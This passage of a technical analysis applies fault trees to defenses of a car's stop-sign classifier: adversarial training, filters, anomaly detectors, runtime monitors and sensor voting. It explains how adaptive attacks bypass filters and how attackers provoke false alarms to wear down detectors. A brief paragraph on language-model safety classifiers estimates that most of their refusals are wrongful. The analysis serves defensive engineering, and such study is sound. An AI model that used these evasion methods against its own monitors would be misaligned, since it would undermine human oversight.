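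The results were worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. Adversarial training made every type of network less able to cope with these conditions, particularly autumn. This suggests that an analyst should also measure the ordinary-error leaf on pictures that differ from the training set. The simulations counted crashes in ordinary driving, so they show the harm the defense does there but not how well it protects against attacks.

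The gesture task gives a more hopeful picture. Lechner and colleagues tested the models on newly collected pictures and attacked the older validation pictures with a limit of 8:

| Network and training | Accuracy on new ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked validation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, ordinary training | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary training | 85.9% | 20.8% |
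| Large vision transformer, adversarial training with perturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The network in the last row was trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters as well as the pictures during training. It scores about 5 points lower than the most accurate model on ordinary pictures and 89 points higher on attacked ones. It is no less accurate on ordinary pictures than the same large network after ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness, but this row does not fit that conclusion well. The carmaker's choice would depend on how often attacks happen.

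These results call for caution because the attack was the iterative gradient sign method, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The attacked pictures also came from the same source as the training pictures, which is probably why accuracy on them was higher than on the new, unattacked pictures. Earlier tests on the physical robot suggested that it needs a validation accuracy above 90%.

The large network does fit the explanation based on size. The n × d rule requires about 360 million parameters for about 1,826 training pictures, each with 256 × 256 pixels and three colours. The large network has 304 million parameters and the small one has 22 million. The rule is only a rough guide here, because all of these networks had already been trained on other pictures.

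### Losses that fall on particular classes

An analyst might take the average loss of nominal accuracy and apply it to stop signs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that the loss is far from even. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and compared the errors in each class. These are the two hardest classes and the two easiest:

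| Class | Ordinary model, ordinary pictures | Hardened model, ordinary pictures | Hardened model, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% wrong | 34.8% wrong | 82.7% wrong |
| Dog | 10.0% wrong | 26.9% wrong | 66.4% wrong |
| Ship | 3.5% wrong | 6.4% wrong | 40.8% wrong |
| Car | 1.8% wrong | 6.1% wrong | 34.3% wrong |

The hardened model misclassifies 15.5% of ordinary pictures on average, but its error rate is more than twice that for cats and less than half that for cars. Cats also gain the least from the defense. The ordinary model misclassifies every attacked picture, while the hardened model correctly classifies 66% of attacked cars but only 17% of attacked cats.

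Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes, one more varied than the other. In a one-feature version of their model, the less varied class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the more varied class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every value below some threshold to the less varied class.

- Ordinary training puts the best threshold at −0.34. It gets 4.8% of the uniform class wrong and 12.1% of the varied class.
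- If an attacker can move each value by 1, the best threshold against the attack is +0.24. On untouched inputs, it gets 1.3% of the uniform class wrong and 18.9% of the varied class.

The attack brings the two classes closer together, and the best response is to move the threshold towards the varied class. Error on the varied class then rises by almost 7 percentage points, while error on the uniform class falls. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, so reporting only the average would hide nearly all of the change in each class.

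Xu and colleagues raise the possibility of a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but badly on a few specific signs. Stop signs are red octagons that vary little, which suggests they are an easy class. If so, their accuracy would fall less than the average suggests. But a worn or half-hidden stop sign may behave like a harder class of its own. The carmaker has to measure the error on stop signs separately, and preferably on worn ones too.

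Accuracy on stop signs measures only how often the model misses them. To assess needless braking, the carmaker also has to measure how often the model mistakes something else for a stop sign. If adversarial training moves a threshold so that the model labels more doubtful pictures as stop signs, the tree for missed signs improves but the tree for needless braking gets worse.

Developers can try to even out accuracy across classes. Xu and colleagues give more weight in training to classes with high errors and adjust the size of the attacks for each class. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes, and lists later repairs up to 2025, including one that adapts the strength of the training attack to each class. But in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), reweighting the classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness, and so did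 raising the accuracy of one important class. That might be a good exchange for the carmaker, who could accept more mistakes on parking signs to get fewer on stop signs, though it would count as a loss on a benchmark that weights all classes equally.

### What a filter removes

Preprocessing leaves the model as it is and alters the picture. Filters remove different things, and each can remove something the model needs.

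| Filter | How it weakens an attack | What it can spoil in an ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour reduction | Rounds colour values, so small shifts disappear | Contrast on a faded sign |
| Smoothing | Averages neighbouring pixels | The outline and letters of a distant sign |
| Compression | Discards fine detail | The same detail when the sign is small |
| Diffusion-based purification | Adds random noise to drown the attacker's changes, then has a generative model reconstruct a clean picture | Real details, which the generative model may replace with plausible ones |
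| Patch masking | Covers one area after another and checks how the label changes, so that some version hides the sticker | The part of the sign that identifies it |

The first two make up feature squeezing. Brink and colleagues report that it stopped or considerably weakened some of the attacks tested on it. They also describe a version of compression that randomly varies how it treats different regions of the picture. They recommend testing how much information every filter loses as well as how well it protects, because a filter alters the original picture and can make it less meaningful.

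For the car, the choice of filter depends largely on the distinction between masks and patches. Rounding and smoothing suit faint changes, but a bold black-and-white sticker stays black and white after rounding, and smoothing only softens its edges. Patch masking suits stickers better, but it depends on the attacker covering a limited area. The carmaker's detector compares the picture with a squeezed copy, so it needs a test with real stickers before anyone relies on the reduction assumed for it earlier.

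An adaptive attacker can work around a filter that rounds colour values by leaving it in place but treating it as a smooth function, only when computing the gradient. Rounding makes the true gradient useless, because a tiny change to a colour value usually doesn't change the output, and this can make the filter look robust.

RobustBench contains a clear case of this, although the filter sits inside the network and not in front of it. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a model's internal features. Its developers added it to models that already had adversarial training:

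| Benchmark | Robust accuracy without the filter | With the filter, under AutoAttack | With the filter, under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the standard attack, the filter seems to add about two points of accuracy. The adapted attack, which replaces the filter's gradient with an approximation, removes the whole gain and leaves both models slightly less accurate than they were without the filter. This difference of about half a point is too small to show that the filter does harm, since the attacks on the models with and without it were not identical. The filter was ineffective, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than 0.1 points for both models. In the tree, the adapted attack belongs under the countermeasure node as its bypass, with a probability of success close to 1.

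### Delay

Brink and colleagues warn that developers must consider how a defense affects running time. A car moving at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a firm but ordinary rate, it needs 32 metres to stop. If the model can first read a sign from 45 metres away, that leaves 13 metres, or 0.93 seconds, between the camera capturing the sign and the brakes engaging.

Colour reduction and light smoothing take very little of that time. Patch masking runs the model once for each mask position. With 36 positions and 10 milliseconds per run, it takes 0.36 seconds unless the car's hardware can do several runs at once. Diffusion-based purification passes the picture through a large network repeatedly. Fifty passes of 20 milliseconds each would take one second, and the car could no longer stop in time.

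Lost detail and delay also reduce the same time margin. If smoothing makes the model first read the sign from 38 metres instead of 45, the time available falls from 0.93 to 0.42 seconds. The masking filter would still fit, but it would leave only 0.06 seconds for everything else. An analyst who tested accuracy on large, clear signs and tested delay separately could approve both filters and still have a car that stops too late.

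Adversarial training adds no computation while the car is driving, because the carmaker does it before selling the car. But if the carmaker uses a much larger network to recover the lost accuracy, that network takes longer to run.

### A harmful filter and a broken one

A smoothing filter that works as designed can still blur a distant sign until the model misreads it. The car can also miss a sign because the filter crashes and delivers no picture. Both failures can happen only if the carmaker has installed the filter, so each belongs under an AND gate with the filter. They need separate leaves because they have different causes and remedies.

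The misreading depends on the sign and the light, so a spare copy of the filter would make the same mistake. The remedy is a weaker filter or a model trained on filtered pictures. The crash depends on the software and hardware, so a restart or a spare may fix it, and the analyst can estimate its frequency as for any other component.

The carmaker also has to decide what the car does if the filter crashes. If the model then receives no picture, the crash alone is enough to make the car miss a sign. If the model receives the unfiltered picture, the crash switches off the defense, but the car misses a sign only if something else also goes wrong, such as a sticker attack. In this second design, the crash resembles accident C3 in the small example, which disabled a defense without causing the top event. The design works less well if the model was trained only on filtered pictures, because unfiltered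 ones differ from its training data.

A filter that runs as intended but lets a redesigned sticker through belongs in neither group. The filter did not cause the attack to succeed, because the sticker would have worked without it. This case is the bypass, which stays in the attack branch.

### Both defenses in the car's trees

Suppose the carmaker is considering adversarial training and a filter. The car could have neither defense, either one alone, or both. Three leaves need a separate rate for each of these four cases.

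| Leaf | Tree | Pictures needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads an ordinary stop sign | Missed sign | Untouched stop signs, including worn and distant ones |
| The model misreads a stop sign with stickers on it | Missed sign | Signs with stickers designed against that particular car |
| The model reports a stop sign where none stands | Needless braking | Road scenes without stop signs |

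That makes twelve rates. The clothing experiment showed that measuring each defense alone and combining the results is unreliable for attacks, though it would save work. It could also be unreliable for ordinary signs. A hardened model that ignores fine detail might lose little accuracy when a filter removes that detail, or the filter might remove the last detail the model still relied on.

With both defenses installed, and with no picture reaching the model if the filter crashes, the tree for a missed sign has an OR gate at the top and these branches:

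- The camera delivers no usable picture (chance).
- The filter is on AND it stops delivering pictures (chance).
- The filter is on AND its delay makes the reading too late for the car to stop (chance).
- The brakes do not respond to the command (chance).
- The model misreads an ordinary sign, at the rate for this car (chance).
- A sticker attack succeeds. All of the following have to happen:
  - The attacker works out a pattern that suits the filter and the hardened model, either on a copy of the model or on a substitute (choice, under an OR gate).
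  - The attacker puts the stickers on the sign (choice).
  - The model misreads the sign with those stickers on it, at the rate for this car (chance).

The filter adds two minimal cut sets, each a single accident, to the original five. The tree for needless braking still has the same two cut sets, and only the rate for mistaken stop signs changes.

The late reading is the easiest of these branches to overlook, because a test on stored photographs has no deadline and would count an answer as correct even if it came after the car had passed the sign.

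## Anomaly detection: false alarms and the responses they trigger

An anomaly detector checks each picture, or the model's reaction to it, and raises an alarm if something looks unusual. Unlike adversarial training or a filter, it changes neither the model nor the picture, so when there is no alarm, the car drives as it would without the detector, apart from the time the check takes. Almost all of the harm a detector causes therefore comes from what the car does after an alarm, and identical detectors can cause quite different accidents in two cars that respond differently.

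### Thresholds and responses

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The score might be the difference between the model's output on a picture and its output on a squeezed copy. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every input catches every attack.

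The response is a separate design decision, and it determines what a false alarm does:

| What the car does after an alarm | What a false alarm then causes |
|---|---|
| Ignores the model and uses the map | Nothing if the map is right, and a missed or imaginary sign if it is out of date |
| Brakes | A needless stop, with the risk that somebody hits the car from behind |
| Hands over to the driver | An interruption, and in time a driver who no longer reacts |
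| Switches to a hardened model | Whatever extra mistakes the hardened model makes on that picture |

*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) uses the last of these responses in a system that predicts an engine's remaining working life. If the detector flags an input, the system uses an adversarially retrained model. Otherwise it uses an ordinarily trained model, which is more accurate on clean data. A false alarm therefore reduces accuracy only on the flagged input, and only by the difference between the two models.

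Handing control to the driver is a poor response for the car, even though it seems cautious. In the earlier braking example, the brakes engaged 0.93 seconds after the camera captured the sign. A driver who has been looking elsewhere is unlikely to take over in that time.

### Eleven hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose that one input in a million is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. For every million inputs, it will raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the probability that any given alarm is genuine is about 0.09%.

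The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

People tend to overlook p, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the formula to a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that affect ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the genuine share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even if the detector still catches every intrusion.

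The carmaker can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then it misses more attacks. Suppose that the scores of ordinary and attacked pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 4.37 standard deviations apart. The curves hardly overlap, so this is a good detector. With one attack per million inputs, its thresholds give these results:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms for each true one |
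|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | about 10,200 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 74% | about 135 |
| 0.0001% | 35% | about 3 |

At the strictest threshold, the detector misses nearly two thirds of the attacks, and most of its alarms are still false.

A false alarm rate per picture also makes it hard to see how often the alarm will go off. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour. The carmaker might require three alarms in a row before the car responds. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving. But false alarms, like a model's mistakes, tend to recur on the same sign, so the carmaker should count alarms per sign or per hour on real roads rather than calculate them from the rate per picture.

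The base rate of attacks also varies by location. Every car that passes a stickered sign at a busy junction encounters the attack, so most alarms there may be genuine. A single car cannot tell whether its alarm is genuine, but a carmaker that collects alarms from many cars could notice that a sign that caused no alarms last week now causes them constantly.

Whether a ratio of 1,100 to 1 is tolerable depends on the response. Consulting a map 1,100 times uses almost no resources, but the ratio is unworkable if a human operator has to respond. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would completely lose trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

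### Why a much better detector is unlikely

A detector that separated adversarial images from clean ones more reliably would help, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that anybody will build one soon. Tramèr proves that detection is only slightly easier than classification, even though a detector has to notice that something is wrong without working out the right label.

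He considers a model that can either label a picture or reject it. The model is robust on a picture, up to distance ε, if it labels the untouched picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. This definition counts a false alarm, the rejection of an untouched picture, as an error.

From such a model one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

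1. Take a picture that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2, and run the model on it. If the model returns a label, use that label.
2. If the model rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the model accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search must succeed, because the model accepts the original picture, which lies within ε/2 of the input. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The model is robust up to that distance, so any label it gives there is correct.

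The search would take far too long with a real network, so nobody can use this classifier in a car, but it is useful for checking published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 per colour value implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these defenses completely.

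The theorem doesn't rule out the 12 claims, since a slow classifier might do what a fast one can't. Tramèr answers that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing time, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. This answer is a judgment about the state of research, not part of the proof.

The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to ε, but the detector accepts and correctly labels only the ordinary pictures on which the classifier was robust. If the classifier was robust on 79% of ordinary pictures, the detector would misread or reject the other 21%. By the base-rate calculation, the false alarm rate needs to be thousands of times lower.

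The car's detector might do better against stickers on a sign than against altered pixels. The theorem concerns an attacker who can choose any change within the permitted distance, whereas someone using stickers has to find a pattern that works in changing light and from several angles. The carmaker would have to show this by testing the detector against stickers designed to get past it.

### Spurious trips

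Engineers in the oil and gas industry have long had to deal with safety equipment that acts when it shouldn't. A safety-instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit and devices such as valves, and it shuts down a process that is getting out of control. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that people often confuse. Their definitions carry over to the car if it brakes after an alarm:

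- A spurious operation is the activation of one element without a real demand. The detector flags an ordinary picture.
- A spurious trip occurs when the system performs its safety function without a real demand. The car brakes.
- A spurious shutdown stops all or part of the process. The car stands still in its lane.

A false alarm does not always trigger a response. If the car responds only after three alarms in a row, a single wrongly flagged picture is a spurious operation but does not cause a trip.

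In their teaching slides, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, draw the two opposite failures as two fault trees for the same equipment. A pipeline has two shutdown valves in a row, and either can stop the flow by itself. The safety function fails only if both valves stay open, so the first tree has an AND gate. The pipeline closes needlessly if either valve closes by itself, so the second tree has an OR gate. If every one of these valve failures has probability 0.01 and they are independent, adding the second valve lowers the probability of a failure to close from 0.01 to 0.0001 and raises that of a needless closure from 0.01 to 0.0199. (Voting among sensors changes this balance in other ways.)

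The leaves in the two trees also need separate data. Jamming can stop a valve from closing, but it cannot make the valve close too early. Similarly, the carmaker can't calculate the detector's false-alarm rate from its missed-attack rate.

Most of a detector's false alarms resemble what Lundteigen and Rausand call a false demand, in which nothing has broken but the system mistakes something harmless, such as a reflection of the sun, for a fire. They also use the term for demands that are real but unintended, such as a flame from welding. For the car, the equivalent of the welding flame is a sticker that a football fan has put on a stop sign without meaning to fool a model. A better detector might ignore the reflection, but it would still be right to detect the sticker. The remedy for the sticker is therefore a milder response or a clean sign.

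Their formula for trips from false demands multiplies the rate of false demands by the probability that the safety system works when called on. So a false alarm needs a working response to do harm, and the added fault branch for needless braking is an AND gate with these inputs:

- The detector is on.
- It flags an ordinary picture in which there is no stop sign (chance).
- The car brakes in response (chance).

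The last of these is nearly certain in a well-built system, so Lundteigen and Rausand usually leave it out of the calculation. But it explains why a more reliable response increases both the protection against attacks and the harm from false alarms.

Engineers disagree about how serious a spurious trip is. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems, classifies it as a safe failure because it normally leaves the equipment in a safe state. OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classifies it as critical because it stops production. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a spurious trip can be dangerous, for instance when an airbag inflates while somebody is driving. Restarting a plant after a needless shutdown also carries risks.

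A chemical process is usually safe once it has stopped, but a car stopped on a motorway is not. This difference also affects what the car should do if its detector fails. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) describes spurious activation as a side effect of fail-safe design, in which the system also shuts the process down when one of its own parts fails or loses power. A car built on that principle would brake whenever its detector failed.

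### Scoring the whole system instead of the alarm

Detection and false alarm rates do not depend on the response, so they cannot measure its effects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. A monitor, in their sense, is any component that watches a model while it runs and raises an alarm when it expects a dangerous mistake. They give each input a safety score S and a mission score M, which sum up how safe the system will be afterwards and how much of its task it will complete. Averaged over all inputs, the measures are:

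- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without the monitor. If S only records whether the monitor let a mistake through, safety gain is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Availability cost is then the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects.

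Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency braking in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its model sees somebody in its path. The monitor stops the car if the contrast of the picture falls too low or if objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. There were 53 runs with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The second test concerned a drone that has lost its position and has to choose a landing place from a camera picture. Its monitor re-examines the candidate places at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or building. They scored both monitors twice, by the mistakes caught and by what happened to the vehicle:

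| System and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, mistakes in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, unsafe places rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | not scored |
| Drone, place finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not scored |

The car's monitor removes three quarters of the hazard when measured per frame, and wrongly rejects 6.5% of frames. When measured by accidents, it prevents about four out of eight and reduces the car's availability by 80%. The results differ mainly because a single alarm stops the car permanently, and each run has up to 220 frames in which one can occur.

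The 80% depends on that rule, and a real car could drive on after a needless stop. The simulation also favors the monitor because the car stops instantly and the score counts only collisions with the pedestrian. A needless stop therefore wastes driving time but never causes an accident. For the stop-sign car, the analyst should let needless braking lower the safety score too, or calculate a separate safety gain for each of the two trees.

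In the drone example, the score includes such harm. If the monitor rejects every candidate landing place, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road. Rejecting a good landing place can therefore make the landing more dangerous, and Guerin and colleagues note that the safety gain is sometimes negative. In those cases, the fault branch that the defense adds to the tree outweighs the attacks or accidents that the defense blocks.

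Later monitors have the same problem. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the same measures for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The model was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test pictures. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, a second checked for unusual brightness, saturation or detail in the picture, and a third compared the model's internal values with those from correct detections.

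| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Properties of the picture | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| The model's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors catch almost half of the model's mistakes and reject 39% of the pictures it reads correctly. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures to score a driving monitor and also attributes lost availability to unnecessary interventions.

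These scores depend on the share of difficult inputs in the test set. In the base-rate example, if every attack would have fooled the model, the safety gain is 0.0000009 and the availability loss is about 0.001. If half the test set were attacks, the same detector would have a safety gain of 0.45 and an availability loss of at most 0.0005. An analyst using such a test should convert its measurements back into rates, then weight those rates by the share of attacks expected on the road.

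Developers of language models use classifiers to check the user's input and the model's output, and an alarm usually triggers a refusal. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that such classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The newer system runs a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more computationally demanding one only on suspicious exchanges, which helped cut computation to a fortieth of that used by the baseline classifier. Neither refusal figure separates wrongful refusals from justified ones. But 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests, and if attacks are much rarer than that, most of those refusals must be wrongful.

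### Needless braking on real roads

Automatic emergency braking is a defense against collisions that adds a fault branch, because it can brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several such cases. None involved a detector for adversarial examples, but they show what can happen when a machine brakes by mistake.

NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas after receiving about 300 complaints. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on 2 July 2026 because the cars had shown little hazard to drivers. Tesla had changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking'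 probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026).

*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) adds that the emergency braking system was not the cause. The cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph while using cruise control or Tesla's driver-assistance features, and drivers reported that no car came to a complete stop. Complaints rose when Tesla dropped radar and relied on cameras alone, but they also rose after news of a recall for phantom braking. Complaint counts therefore partly reflect publicity, and they do not give a probability for a leaf without the distance driven.

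Trucks have a worse record. NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints that they had braked for nothing, in some cases stopping completely in a travel lane. The case was still open in late November 2026, according to *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* in the trucking magazine Land Line. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that investigators had reviewed hundreds of reports on Freightliner and Western Star trucks, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

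The contrast with Tesla fits the view that the harm comes from the response. A car that slows by 15 mph and stays in its lane gives the driver behind time to react, while a truck that stops suddenly on a motorway may not. Differences in vehicle weight and in how incidents are reported could also explain some of the contrast.

Land Line also describes Paccar's November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks. The radar software did not save its settings and went back to a default, so it treated the radar as being further to the left than it was. The truck could then mistake an object in the next lane for one in its own. Paccar had eight reports of the problem and no injuries. This defense was broken, whereas truckers who complained to NHTSA about their trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass were describing a system that worked as built. The two failures need separate leaves in the tree,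 as do a filter that crashes and a filter that blurs a sign.

NHTSA's braking rule of May 2024 covers light vehicles but not heavy trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that new cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Safety advocates call this an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, though some headlines present the extension as settled.

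In the tests that NHTSA cites, cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. A manufacturer could reduce these misses by making the system brake on weaker evidence, but with the same sensors this would cause more needless braking. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) points out that the existing rule also includes tests intended to limit false activations. These tests guard against needless braking to some extent.

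### Alarms that an attacker provokes

The false alarms described so far are accidents, but an attacker who knows that the car brakes after an alarm can trigger one on purpose by putting something at the roadside that the detector will flag. The tree for needless braking had no attacker in it before the carmaker added the detector, so the detector adds an attack branch as well as a fault branch.

This attack is easier than the one the detector is meant to stop. An attacker who wants the car to miss a stop sign needs a pattern that leads the model to a particular kind of mistake, but any picture that is strange enough will set off an alarm. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the mildest of three levels of random noise was enough to make the monitor that checks brightness and detail reject practically all the pictures, although the model still got 68% of them right. They consider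 many rejections acceptable under such conditions because the conditions are rare. That may be true when the cause is bad weather or a faulty camera, but an attacker can create the conditions at will.

Using the map instead of braking moves part of the attack branch to the other tree rather than removing it. An attacker can find a new stop sign that the map doesn't show and provoke an alarm there, so that the car ignores a model that would have read the sign correctly. A false alarm and a gap in the map rarely coincide by accident, but an attacker can choose a place where the gap already exists. Multiplying the probabilities of the two accidents would therefore badly understate the risk.

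Provoked alarms can also make another attack easier. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and take a real one less seriously. An attacker could create the same conditions by provoking alarms for weeks, until the carmaker raises the threshold or drivers turn the detector off. Some anomaly detectors also keep learning what is normal, and Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually train such a detector to accept an attack. Both methods belong under the countermeasure node as ways to defeat the detector. If the car brakes after an alarm, provoking an alarm therefore appears in both trees, as a step towards a missed sign and as a cause of needless braking.

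With that response, the tree for needless braking has an OR gate at the top and these branches:

- The model reports a stop sign where none stands (chance).
- The brakes engage without a command (chance).
- The detector is on AND it flags an ordinary picture (chance).
- The detector is on AND an attacker puts up something that it flags (choice).

Raising the threshold makes accidental false alarms rarer, but it does much less to prevent provoked ones, because the attacker can show the car something stranger. A higher threshold is most helpful to an attacker who uses a subtle sticker, because the sticker can then evade the detector that the carmaker bought to catch it. A gentler response, such as slowing down gradually while the car checks the map, reduces the harm from both kinds of false alarm if the car sees the sign early enough.

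## Sensor fusion and ensembles: redundancy that moves risk between missed and false detections

A carmaker can compare a picture with a second source, such as a laser scanner, or have several models read it, instead of checking the picture for anything strange. The car then needs a rule for combining answers that differ. On the pipeline with two shutdown valves, the second valve made a failure to close less likely and a needless closure more likely. Two sensors can shift the risk toward either missed or false detections, depending on the rule.

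### Either sensor or both

Suppose the camera misses 1% of stop signs, and a laser scanner that recognises them by their octagonal shape misses 2%. Where there is no stop sign, the camera reports one 0.1% of the time and the scanner 0.3%. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the car brakes when either sensor detects a sign, it misses a sign only when both sensors do, so the miss rates multiply to give 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. It brakes needlessly when either sensor detects a sign that isn't there, so the false-detection rates roughly add, giving 1 − 0.999 × 0.997 ≈ 0.004.

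If the car brakes only when both sensors report a sign, the formulas for missed signs and needless braking swap. The car misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298 of all signs, almost three times as many as with the camera alone. Needless braking falls to 0.001 × 0.003 = 0.000003.

A third source allows a majority vote. Suppose the car's map lacks 3% of stop signs and shows one at 0.2% of places that have none. If the car brakes when at least two of the three sources report a sign, it misses a sign when at least two of them miss it:

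m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃ − 2m₁m₂m₃ = 0.0002 + 0.0003 + 0.0006 − 0.000012 ≈ 0.0011

The subtraction is needed because each of the first three terms includes the signs that all three sources miss, so those signs are counted three times. The same formula gives the rate of needless braking.

| The car brakes if a sign appears to | Missed signs | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | 1% | 0.1% |
| The camera or the scanner | 0.02% | 0.4% |
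| The camera and the scanner | 3.0% | 0.0003% |
| Any of the three sources | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| At least two of the three | 0.11% | 0.0011% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0000006% |

Only the two-out-of-three vote beats the camera on both counts. Every other combination improves one of the car's trees and makes the other worse.

If the car brakes only when at least k of its n sensors report a sign, the tree for needless braking has a k-out-of-n gate and the tree for a missed sign has an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n gate. With two sensors, requiring both reports puts an AND gate in the needless-braking tree and an OR gate in the missed-sign tree, and requiring only one swaps the gates.

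### How many sensors an attacker has to deceive

The same gates apply to attacks. An attacker has to deceive k sources to create a phantom sign and blind n − k + 1 sources to hide a real one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, which is three for a car with two sensors, so one of the attacks still needs only one sensor. A two-out-of-three vote is the smallest arrangement in which both attacks require two sensors.

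Suppose creating a phantom costs the attacker 12 on the camera and 40 on the scanner. If either sensor alone can make the car brake, the attacker picks the one that costs less to deceive, so a phantom still costs 12, as it did before the carmaker added the scanner. If the scanner cost only 5 to deceive, adding it would have lowered the cost to 5. So under this rule, an extra sensor can lower the cost of a phantom but never raise it. If both sensors have to agree, a phantom costs 52, but the attacker can hide a real sign by blinding only the sensor that costs less to blind.

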